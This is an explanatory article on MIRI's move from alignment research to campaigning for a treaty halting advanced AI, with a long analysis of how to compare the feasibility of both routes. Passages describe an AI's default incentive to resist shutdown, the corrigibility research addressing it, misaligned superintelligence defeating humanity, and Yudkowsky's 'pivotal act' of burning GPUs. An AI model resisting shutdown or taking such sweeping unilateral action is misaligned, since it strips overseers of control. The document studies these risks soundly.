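# MIRI's Turn from Alignment Research to a Treaty Halting Advanced AI, and Whether It Judges Both by the Same Standard

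## MIRI and its move from research to campaigning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people. For most of its history, its staff worked on the technical problem of how to build such a system without causing a catastrophe. Since 2023 they have put most of their effort into persuading governments to agree to an international treaty that would stop everyone from building one. The campaign's best-known product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by two of MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares.

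Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins and still works there as a research fellow. He also started LessWrong, the web forum where much of the debate about MIRI's ideas takes place. Nate Soares was chief executive until 2023 and is now president. Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, became chief executive in October 2023, and he and Soares share much of the work of talking to policymakers.

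### Alignment, superintelligence and the fear of extinction

Alignment is the technical problem of building an AI that reliably pursues what its makers intend. The problem arises because engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of the book, that they arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure and let a fairly simple algorithm adjust them for months while it processes trillions of words. The finished numbers determine the system's behavior, but nobody can predict that behavior by looking at 500 billion of them. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted." They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behavior. On its *Research* page, MIRI defines alignment in terms of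 smarter-than-human AI, which people must be able to build and deploy without an extinction-level catastrophe. A well-behaved chatbot does not show that anyone has solved the problem under that definition.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. In *The Problem*, a long statement of its position, MIRI gives reasons to think that AI will not stall at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI more computing power just by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. MIRI also cites the board game Go, in which programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. MIRI's staff are less definite about dates. When they first published the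 text, in December 2024, they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

The expectation of extinction depends on several further claims. Training rewards an AI for succeeding at tasks, and a system that succeeds at hard tasks behaves as if it wanted something, as a chess program does when it defends its queen and lays traps. Training does not determine what that something is. Evolution favored humans who survived and reproduced, but humans ended up craving ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training an AI to be helpful and honest could similarly leave it with strange goals that become apparent only in new circumstances. A superintelligence with such goals would have little reason to keep people alive, and they think humanity would lose to it as a cavalry regiment from 1825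 would lose to a modern army. Kraus takes the danger seriously but thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what would happen in the world before anyone built one.

Many researchers outside MIRI share its fear, though not its confidence. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%, and on another occasion put the existential threat at more than 50%. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and two current employees confirmed some of what Coxon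 said. Fortune (2026) quoted one of them, Anthropic's head of alignment science Evan Hubinger, as writing that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill people en masse. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic and, according to Kraus, once told the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

### From building AI to studying its dangers

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into what he at first called the "Friendly AI problem" and concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 its staff mostly built communities of people worried about threats to human survival and of people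 who wanted to reason better in general. The second group is now known as the rationality community.

In 2013 MIRI shifted its main effort to mathematical research, under the name Agent Foundations. Some of this work was on *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Suppose an AI always picks the action that scores highest on a utility function, a fixed numerical measure of outcomes. Being switched off would usually keep it from reaching a high score, so by default it has an incentive to prevent that. MIRI's researchers analyzed utility functions meant to make the AI shut down safely when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to block the button or cause someone to press it. The AI also had to pass the shutdown behavior on to any new subsystems it created.

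A second line of work, *logical induction*, produced an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. It treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. The main condition on the prices is, roughly, that no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from them. Results of this kind concern reasoning agents in general and don't include methods for training any particular AI system.

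From 2017 to 2020 MIRI concentrated on new, more engineering-heavy research directions. Outsiders saw little of this work. An employee recalled in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal that the institute had made its research closed by default, for fear of accelerating progress toward superintelligence. Spending peaked in 2020, at $7.7 million. That December Soares wrote that the push had largely failed, and MIRI spent the next two years scaling back and looking for other plans. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity." The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but its pessimism was real.

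### The turn to policy

The institute changed course in 2023, having lost more of its hope that alignment research would succeed in time and gained some hope that governments might listen. In March of that year Yudkowsky used an article in TIME magazine to call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Bourgon set out the new strategy in an update published in January 2024. (MIRI's own pages therefore date the turn sometimes to 2023, when the priorities changed, and sometimes to 2024, when the public heard about it.)

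The update listed three objectives: policy, communications and research. The policy objective was to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. Communications would mainly support that objective. Research, including alignment research, remained an objective, but Bourgon expected it to rank below the other two. If governments lacked the will for a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an *off switch*, meaning the legal and technical capacity to stop AI development if they later decided to. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term lay in research.

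In MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, Harlan Stewart announced a technical AI governance team, which then consisted of Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett and hoped to grow to five to eight people by the end of the year. The team studies the engineering questions behind regulation, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for the most advanced AI, and where AI companies' own safety policies fall short. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page also lists the off switch among the team's areas of work. In late 2025 the team published a draft international agreement.

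On May 29, 2024, MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy, with the stated objective "Shut it Down". MIRI wants to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff, but it also wants to reach their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and the voters whom elected politicians want to please. It does not expect to persuade a supermajority of recognized AI experts and does not think it needs to.

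MIRI's tone is deliberately blunt. Several people had urged its communications manager to be more diplomatic and to stay within opinions that politicians treat as respectable. MIRI declined, partly because other organizations already take that approach and partly because it believes that only the full message could move governments to act so drastically. It left protests and demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities to other groups. Its own plans included "a short, powerful book for general audiences."

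That book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went on sale on September 16, 2025. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and both The New Yorker and The Guardian put it among their best books of the year. Its endorsers were unusually mixed and included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI described journalists' reactions as often polarized, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. Producing and promoting the book cost MIRI far more than it brought in, but it did get the attention of some legislators. In a post for the first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January 2026.

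MIRI now looks more like a campaign with a policy research arm than the mathematical institute it was in 2013. In its June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), MIRI introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service, and reported an op-ed in The Hill calling on the US government to lead a global halt. The Technical Governance Team had six new papers due at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The book was out in seven other languages, and a Mandarin edition was on the way.

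MIRI still does some alignment research. It calls this work "a fairly small part of our activities" on its *Research* page, and in the 2025 appeal it mentions only a small amount of in-house work. MIRI projected spending about $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million for research. The research budget also covers most of the governance work, so alignment probably receives well under a quarter of the total.

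### Two judgements that seem to conflict

MIRI regards alignment research as "extremely unlikely to succeed in time." Yet it tells its donors that the situation is not hopeless, because superintelligence does not exist yet and humanity can still halt its development. A skeptic may ask why a halt is any more promising than the research. MIRI holds that human survival depends on a globally coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium, and it worries that the usual political process will reduce strong legislation to useless compromises. In 2024 it admitted that sweeping legislation did not seem close. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told an online forum that there had been "no serious discussion" in the Senate of the threat from AI.

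So the treaty also has a short deadline, little progress to show and little room for partial success. If those facts make alignment nearly hopeless, they should also count against the treaty. On this view, MIRI either judges politics by a gentler standard than science or backs the treaty only because it has ruled out everything else.

MIRI's defenders can reply that the two problems are different in kind. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and political will alone would not supply the missing knowledge. Governments do know how to negotiate treaties, and Sanders, at the same forum, pointed to what countries had already done about nuclear weapons. Governments lack the willingness, but people can change their minds faster than a young science can mature. MIRI also calls persuading governments "the most viable path," a comparative claim that could be true even if every path were unlikely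 to succeed. A halt would not mean giving up on alignment, since MIRI still wants humanity to build superintelligence someday, once people know how to do so safely. Finally, MIRI expects that a failed attempt to align a superintelligence would kill everyone, whereas campaigners who fail to get a treaty can try again, as long as nobody has built a superintelligence in the meantime.

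## What judging two routes by the same standard requires

Calling alignment nearly hopeless and a treaty achievable is contradictory only if the two phrases refer to the same thing. "Nearly hopeless" usually describes how likely something is, while "achievable" often describes what people could do if they chose to. For example, a government could abolish its army next month, but it is very unlikely to. The two phrases can refer to at least four different things.

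### Four things that get confused

The *overall odds* of a route are the probability that it succeeds, with every obstacle counted. The obstacles include running out of time for alignment research and, for a treaty, governments never wanting one.

*Conditional feasibility* is the probability that a route would work if a named obstacle went away. Political philosophers have worked on this idea because overall odds are a poor guide to what people mean by "feasible." Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue* that Australia could easily invade Tuvalu, though it is virtually certain not to. Another stock example, from the philosopher David Estlund, is a lecturer who would never dance like a chicken in front of a class but could do it if they tried, so the dance is still feasible. In 2007 Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood proposed that an action is feasible if the agent would be reasonably likely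 to succeed if they tried. Under that definition, a treaty could be highly feasible even if it is almost certain not to happen.

The definition has a weakness that matters for treaties. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, imagines everyone on Earth who is able to touch their own nose doing so next Tuesday. If they all tried, they would very likely succeed, so under the definition this is more feasible than a football team carrying out a plan to score. That seems absurd, because nobody has a way to get billions of people to try on the same day. A similar problem arises for individuals. Southwood describes an imaginary version of the swimmer Michael Phelps whose phobia of jellyfish is so severe that he cannot attempt a rescue, though he would succeed if he did. The condition "if governments wanted a treaty" could leave out the same difficulty, since getting them to want one may be the hardest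 part.

Stemplowska's solution is to separate people who are unwilling from people who are unable. Roughly, people are merely unwilling if they could know what to do and some conceivable incentive would get them to do it, however much they dislike the idea. With extraordinary luck, someone without medical training might save a patient by performing open heart surgery, but the operation is not feasible for that person. Ending child prostitution is extremely unlikely but may still be feasible, because the people involved could know what each of them has to do and many don't want to do it.

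On this account, alignment looks more like the surgery because people lack the knowledge, while a treaty looks more like the second case because governments lack the will. MIRI can therefore call the treaty more feasible without applying a double standard. But this ranking doesn't show which is more likely to happen, and it assumes that governments could act together. Southwood warns that a group may be unable to cooperate even when each member could do its own part.

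The same gap appears in more recent arguments for optimism. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what exactly would go wrong if four of the most powerful people in AI (Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) decided together that they wanted a mutual pause. That is a fair question, and people who call coordination impossible ought to answer it. But it is about whether a pause would be feasible if the four wanted one, and even a very reassuring answer would leave open whether they will ever decide that they do.

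*Tractability* is how much the chance of success rises with additional effort. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, defines it more exactly as the share of the remaining problem that people should expect to solve by doubling the direct effort on it. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem gets the same score as a guaranteed 10% reduction, so gradual work can be compared with all-or-nothing projects. Both a treaty and alignment are closer to all-or-nothing.

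Tractability may vary less than people assume. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, assumes that each doubling of resources solves a similar fraction of a problem. If that fraction is 10% for a baseline problem, one that is ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, before anyone could expect to solve 10% of it. Kwa thinks that most problems people seriously consider are easier than that. One exception is a problem that nobody knows how to begin, which the mathematician Richard Hamming gave as the reason Bell Labs did no work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. A commenter on the post linked this exception to MIRI, because MIRI's Rob Bensinger had reported that the organization saw no "promising angle of attack on the core problem" of AI risk. So a pessimist about alignment can mean that extra effort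 would barely help, which is a stronger claim than that success is unlikely.

Finally, a *comparative claim* ranks one route above the others, however poor they all are. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about AI safety, explained how to argue against such a claim in a comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a post by Wei Dai about MIRI's old plan to build a safe, world-altering AI. As Byrnes understood it, the case for that plan was that it was very bad but every alternative was worse. Critics can't refute this case by listing the plan's faults, because its supporters already admit them. They have to compare the plan with another one. Likewise, anyone who objects that a treaty is unlikely has to compare it with an alternative.

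### An example with invented numbers

These figures are made up, and nobody at MIRI has endorsed them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the major governments will develop the political will for a treaty, and an 80% chance that the treaty works if they do. The treaty route's overall chance of success is then 5% of 80%, or 4%. Suppose also that alignment researchers have a 5% chance of getting the decades they need, and a 60% chance of success if they get them. The alignment route's overall chance is then 3%.

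| Route | Chance that the main obstacle goes away | Chance of success if it does | Overall odds | Overall odds after effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 5% (political will) | 80% | 4% | 4.8% |
| Alignment | 5% (decades to work) | 60% | 3% | 4% |

A campaigner who compares the treaty's 80% with alignment's 3% makes the treaty look almost 27 times as promising. The comparison is unfair because the 80% assumes that the treaty's main obstacle has been overcome, while the 3% still accounts for alignment's. An alignment researcher could make the opposite mistake by comparing alignment's 60% with the treaty's 4%, which would make alignment look 15 times as promising. It is fair to compare 4% for the treaty with 3% for alignment, and that difference is small enough that a slight change in any of the guesses would reverse it.

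Comparing 80% with 60% is fair in that it assumes each route gets the conditions it needs. But those conditions may not be equally likely. If researchers had a 20% chance of getting the decades they need, alignment's overall odds would rise to 12%, three times the treaty's, even though its conditional feasibility would still be lower.

The route with the better overall odds may not be the best use of the next dollar. Suppose that doubling the campaign for a treaty would raise the chance of political will from 5% to 6%, while doubling alignment research would raise its chance of success, given decades, from 60% to 80%. The treaty's overall odds would rise by 0.8 percentage points and alignment's by a full point. Extra effort would do more for alignment, even though the treaty has better overall odds both before and after.

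Cost can reverse the answer again. If the campaign's current budget is $10 million and the research budget is $100 million, doubling the campaign costs a tenth as much as doubling the research, and each dollar spent on it buys eight times as much improvement. For this reason, 80,000 Hours scores the size of existing efforts separately, as "neglectedness." An organization can therefore reasonably work on a route it considers less likely to succeed than another, and can move its staff from research to campaigning without having concluded that a treaty is likely.

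### Five tests

These distinctions suggest five requirements for anyone who wants to judge alignment and a treaty by a common standard.

1. The comparison uses the same quantity for both routes.
2. Both routes carry the same burden of proof.
3. The whole route to safety counts, not only its first step.
4. Setbacks lower confidence by the same rule on both sides.
5. People who hold the view can name, in advance, evidence that would make them give it up.

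The burden of proof is easy to shift without anyone noticing. Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an imaginary Science Czar who judges research on the minimum wage. When economists find that a minimum wage helps, the czar asks for stronger statistics, then for a randomized trial, and then worries that other teams may have left contrary results unpublished. But when another team finds a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction, in six Ohio restaurants, the czar declares the debate over. Each demand is sensible on its own, so the fault shows up only when someone checks whether the czar makes the same demands of both sides.

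The czar could become consistent by holding the Ohio study to a higher standard or the others to a lower one. Likewise, if MIRI turns out to judge alignment research more harshly than the treaty, that won't show which judgement it should change. It may be too pessimistic about the research or too optimistic about the politics.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made the opposite charge, complaining that people worried about AI applied "different standards of ambition" to alignment and to slowing AI down. They responded to the enormous difficulty of alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but took the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason not to try. Grace also suspected them of treating limited obstacles as unlimited ones, so that a regulation seemed worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects, and a delay seemed like no delay at all if it could not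 last forever. An equal burden of proof rules out this mistake for both routes. Anyone who gives an imperfect treaty credit for the delay it achieves should also give an imperfect alignment method credit for the danger it removes, or explain why the cases differ.

Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) distinguish an evidential burden of proof, which depends on how probable a claim was to begin with, from a prudential one, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do. MIRI expects a failed attempt at alignment to kill everyone, so it can reasonably want far more assurance before anyone builds a superintelligence than before anyone signs a treaty, without applying a double standard. But the prudential burden affects when to act, not how likely something is. People should cancel a flight over a 1% chance of a crash but needn't cancel a picnic over a 1% chance of rain, even though the probabilities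 are equal. Likewise, the danger of extinction justifies demanding great confidence in an alignment method, but it isn't evidence that the method is less likely to work. The harm from mistakes also matters for a treaty, because a government that wrongly trusted one could miss a secret project until it was too late.

Counting the whole route guards against making one route look easier by defining it more narrowly. 80,000 Hours warns that people can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it, and that narrow problems tend to do better than broad ones. For example, "combating malaria" looks better than "global health." Similarly, "getting a treaty signed" will look easier than "making superintelligence safe," because the first is a step and the second is a final result. Byrnes made a related point about timing, understanding Yudkowsky's current view to be that the best anyone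 can hope for is to delay superintelligence, perhaps by an extra decade or two, and that people would still need another plan after that.

This can reverse the ranking of the two routes, as the invented odds show. Suppose the treaty's 4% is the chance of a successful halt, and people then have a 60% chance of solving alignment during it. The chance that a treaty leads to a safe superintelligence is then 2.4%, below the 3% for alignment. The two figures also overlap, because a halt is one way for researchers to get the decades they need. Someone who would be satisfied with an indefinite halt could keep the 4%, but would have to factor in the chance that the halt lasts.

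Applying the same rule to two setbacks does not always mean reacting to them equally. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a route is workable, and then a year passes without success. If a workable route had a 90% chance of producing nothing that year, confidence should fall only slightly, to about 47%. If it had only a 40% chance of producing nothing, confidence should fall to about 29%. (Both figures assume that an unworkable route always fails.) So a supporter of the treaty may lose little confidence after a lost vote and much more after a failed research program, provided there were good reasons to expect more lost votes than failed programs, and those reasons were not invented after the defeats.

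Psychologists have studied two ways that people apply a double standard to evidence. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* distinguishes confirmation bias, the uncritical acceptance of evidence that fits a person's political outlook, from disconfirmation bias, the excessive scrutiny of evidence that doesn't. A campaigner might show the first by treating every sympathetic remark from a senator as progress, and the second by finding a fatal flaw in every promising alignment result. But uneven scrutiny alone is weak evidence of bias. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* notes that people rate arguments as less sound when the conclusions conflict with what they already believe, and that this can be rational. One new finding should not overturn a belief that rests on a large body of reliable evidence. A critic who accuses MIRI of bias on this ground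 would have to show that its prior beliefs about alignment and politics do not justify the difference in scrutiny.

A failure should also count for more when people have less left to try. Commenters under Kwa's post discussed a student who has spent 100 hours on a math problem without solving it. One said the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably more than 1%, even if the problem looked very hard. Another thought that less than 1% could be reasonable if the student had used every available tool and could not learn new ones. Judging both routes this way means asking how many untried ideas remain in alignment research and how many untried arguments, allies and incentives remain in politics.

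The last requirement matters because supporters of either route can easily excuse its failure. If a treaty fails, its supporters can always blame a lack of will and go on claiming that a treaty would work if governments wanted one. Optimists about alignment can always say that researchers needed more time. Stemplowska noticed the same problem with individuals. Whatever someone sacrificed in a failed attempt, an observer can still suspect that they didn't really try.

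Naming the evidence in advance makes the excuse harder to use. A supporter of the treaty might accept that the 80% is too high if governments publicly commit to a halt and then cannot agree on an inspection system. The 5% would need separate evidence, such as whether years of campaigning change any votes. A pessimist about alignment should likewise be able to describe a research result that would restore hope, even if nobody expects to see it.

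### Inconsistent, mistaken or biased

A person's beliefs can be inconsistent at a single time. For example, someone who gives a treaty a 4% chance, and a treaty followed by successful alignment a 10% chance, has made a mistake regardless of the facts about AI or politics, because two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Most accusations of a double standard are less clear-cut. They usually concern evidence that a person weighs heavily in one case and lightly in another, so the critic also has to show that the two cases are alike.

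Consistency over time is a separate matter. People can reasonably reject a treaty in one decade and campaign for it in the next if they learned something in between, but they should explain what they learned and why it was enough to change their minds. Even then, their original position may have been a mistake given what they knew. Wei Dai argues in a post that MIRI's plan of around 2013 was a bad one on the evidence available at the time, before anyone had discovered how hard alignment would be. If Dai is right, MIRI made an error of judgement then, whether or not it was consistent in dropping the plan later.

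A consistent view can still be false. Someone who gives every plan a 1% chance applies the same standard to all of them and may be wrong about all of them. The Slate Star Codex essay ends with a mock Western in which Protagoras, one of a gang of Greek philosophers turned cattle thieves, boasts of being its only consistent member. The others dropped their theories when these became inconvenient, but he had said from the start that self-interest determined the truth. Meeting the five tests would clear MIRI of a double standard, but finding out whether MIRI is right would still require evidence about AI and governments.

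A third kind of fault, motivated reasoning, lies in how people came to hold a view. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews considerable evidence that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach, but only if they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. This makes the bias hard for others to spot, since a motivated person will usually have respectable arguments. It is another reason to name the decisive evidence beforehand, when nobody yet knows which justification will be convenient.

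People on every side of this dispute may have motives for believing what they do. Those who have given up on alignment have a reason to want a treaty to be possible, because the alternative is despair. Alignment researchers have reasons to want their work to matter. Grace lists less noble reasons why people may have avoided the idea of slowing AI down, including the hope of living long enough to enjoy its benefits and the intellectual appeal of working out how minds work. Such motives justify a closer look at someone's arguments, but they don't show that the conclusion is false, because a person who believes in a treaty out of desperation may still be right.

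## Why MIRI once ruled out a worldwide halt, and why it changed its mind

One afternoon in early September 2021, Yudkowsky let invited guests question him anonymously in an online chat room about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. One guest asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He replied that it came mainly from technical ones. Even in a much better social situation, he said, a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone between three months and two years later. He thought a handful of major governments could not stop it either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

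A guest objected that this sounded like a coordination problem, because humanity could not agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been considering a world with "a collective telepathic hivemind." He had written fiction about a civilization that shut down progress in its computing industry and built powerful computers only in one hidden base, but Earth "was never going to go down that route." He said that "we have a technical problem" relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination. The transcript came out that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

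He concluded that the problem was technical because he assumed the world's willingness to cooperate couldn't change. Someone who assumed instead that alignment research would stay in its poor state could have concluded from the same facts that the problem was political.

Yudkowsky expected the AI company DeepMind to reach AGI first and another company to follow about a year later. If that second company was Anthropic, it might also hold back. But within two years the technology would reach Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies that stole the code from one another. Many of them would gladly build it because they thought it would be exciting or profitable and didn't expect it to destroy the world.

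Another guest asked about making every AGI project harder by spreading public fear of the research. "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" Yudkowsky asked. He worried that a frightened public might prevent anyone from using any breakthrough in alignment, or that officials would use the fear to argue that their own country should build AGI first. A guest pointed out that public hostility had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that this hostility had blocked good uses along with bad ones and had driven the science into other countries. He didn't want to dismiss the whole strategy, but he couldn't see how it would lead to victory.

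So he thought governments would never agree to a halt, and that a delay would achieve nothing without a plan for using it. Good news about public opinion could resolve only the first objection.

Yudkowsky also acknowledged that his pessimism about coordination could be self-fulfilling. In a preface to the transcript, he passed on a reminder from the researcher Andrew Critch that people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. He added that some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them.

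### What he wrote in 2017 and 2022

A similar view to the one in the chat appears in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which grades AGI projects on qualities such as secrecy, trustworthy leadership and resources. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who wanted to know what a good project would look like, and MIRI released it nearly unedited more than four years later. Under resources, he added a grade above "excellent" and called it "unrealistic." It described a single worldwide effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, with far more computing power than anyone else, ten or more extra years to spend on alignment, and something to keep rival projects from starting.

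That would have amounted to a worldwide halt with one exception, and he told readers not to attempt it. He thought they could not put trustworthy leaders in charge of such a project, so they would only create a more dangerous competitor. If its AI turned out to be controllable, the people in command might use it to cause suffering on an enormous scale. He distrusted government involvement so much that he expected even an attempt to win protection from Iceland to make things worse. A LessWrong commenter has since called the document MIRI's first statement in favor of a pause. That reading is hard to accept, because Yudkowsky was discussing who should build AGI and did not consider an agreement that nobody should.

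Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted the organization's 2017 strategy in a comment below Yudkowsky's document. The strategy works backward from a good long-run future and does not include diplomacy among its steps. To reach such a future, humanity would first need a stable period in which to think, which would require ending the immediate danger. That would take some powerful technology, which MIRI thought would most likely come from a limited, aligned AGI built by a careful project with a lead over its rivals.

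In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster. The fourth was that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, "are everywhere" and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. If all the powerful developers held back together, he argued, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

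In the list, he wrote that somebody would instead have to use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act," a single large intervention that prevents everyone else from building a deadly AGI. His example was burning all the world's GPUs. He said he didn't advocate that and had chosen it to convey roughly how much power the act would need.

MIRI therefore accepted the need for some kind of worldwide halt well before 2023, but thought a machine was more likely to impose one than governments were. In Grace's caricature of this attitude, people arrogant enough to think they might build a god-machine say they "aren't delusional" enough to try coordinating with others. Wei Dai had been arguing with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he pointed out that burning the GPUs wouldn't work for long either, because everyone would start making new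 ones the next day. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about voluntary restraint. A halt imposed by a machine would have needed some way to last, just as a treaty would.

In comments on his "death with dignity" post of April 2022, he challenged people who hoped for a political solution: "How about if you solve a ban on gain-of-function research first". (Gain-of-function research alters viruses or other organisms to give them new abilities, such as spreading more easily.) He thought this ban would be far easier to win than one on AGI, and that campaigners would gain experience if they succeeded or lose a dangerous optimism if they failed. The test was reasonable, and he proposed it before anyone knew the result.

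### Three assumptions that might explain the old view

In 2025, Dai said that for about 20 years nearly everyone in AI safety had favored trying to build a safe superintelligence over coordinating a pause. Apart from Dai's own posts, the closest to an early exception Dai could recall was Brian Tomasik's 2013 essay on international cooperation, and Tomasik still suspected that research like MIRI's did more good. Another LessWrong user suggested three assumptions that could have kept a halt off the agenda.

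The first explanation was that computing power would not be a bottleneck. Proposals for a halt now rely mainly on controlling chips, which would be useless if a few clever people could build a superintelligence on ordinary computers. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people were thinking about, and no free country would put up with that. Another commenter compared the task to stamping out the drug trade. Yudkowsky's 2022 list supports this explanation in part. He expected that weaker and weaker groups would become able to build AGI with a shrinking share of the world's computing power. But he also wrote that stopping hardware progress was one way the deadline could be lifted, so he can't have thought computing power was irrelevant.

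The second assumption was that AI would go from unimpressive to superintelligent very fast. That would leave no years in which the public could talk to a clever but fairly harmless AI and politicians could argue about it. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky had predicted that people would think AGI was close only when an AI seemed smart in conversation, by which time it would already be AGI. He was no less confident in the 2021 chat. When asked how likely a very fast takeoff was, he said that reality had gone even further in his direction than he had argued in an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

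The third was that a loud campaign against AGI might teach people how to build it, or at least make them want to. MIRI had already closed its own research for a similar reason. It also had the example of Elon Musk in mind. He had taken the danger seriously enough to back a new AI laboratory, OpenAI, and in the 2017 document Yudkowsky accused him of having started "an openness fad and an arms race."

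The user who listed these assumptions found the first two much more convincing than the third, and guessed that the assumptions had influenced people's thinking without anyone stating them. Dai was not satisfied. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, did not share the assumptions, and during the 2010s more and more safety researchers came to agree with him, including some at DeepMind and OpenAI. Yet no significant campaign for a pause appeared before 2022. If the assumptions had been the main obstacle, the people who rejected them should have been the first to propose a pause.

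Dai's comparison counts against the explanation, though it isn't a clean test. People who expected slower progress may also have expected more chances to correct their mistakes, and so had less reason to want a halt. Some of them worked for the companies a halt would have stopped. The assumptions could have mattered a great deal at MIRI even if researchers elsewhere had other reasons for ignoring the idea.

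Some people seem never to have examined whether AI research could be stopped. One participant in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* came to the field around 2011 by reading nearly everything Yudkowsky had written. At the time, they believed that nobody could stop AI research, so the task was to prepare the ideas for a minimal AI that could shut it down. Looking back, they did not know why they had believed this.

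### Whether the plan to build safe AI crowded out a halt

Besides blaming MIRI for overlooking an option, Dai argues that its plan to build a world-altering AI predictably inspired others to join the race and made it very hard for anyone calling for a pause to attract attention or money. The evidence that it inspired others comes from the history of DeepMind. Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Ten years later Legg co-founded DeepMind, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

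Steven Byrnes replied that Dai was treating two separate decisions as one: MIRI's attempt to build a safe AI, and Yudkowsky's choice to talk loudly about how important superintelligence would be. The introduction to Thiel was part of the second. Byrnes doubted that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had been trying to beat MIRI, and thought Hassabis more likely expected MIRI to fail at building anything powerful. Byrnes thought that talking about superintelligence probably did bring it closer, but that it also helped create the field of alignment, and Dai himself had urged the institute in 2004 to put more resources into publicizing the danger.

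This is a good answer to the charge of starting a race. It is a weaker answer to the charge of crowding out, since an organization can use up the available attention and money without inspiring any competitors. On the second charge, Byrnes mostly argued that nothing of value had been lost, because superintelligence requires ideas more than computing power, people are already working on those ideas, and somebody will eventually build it. So in 2025, a researcher who takes the danger as seriously as MIRI does still held the first of the three assumptions.

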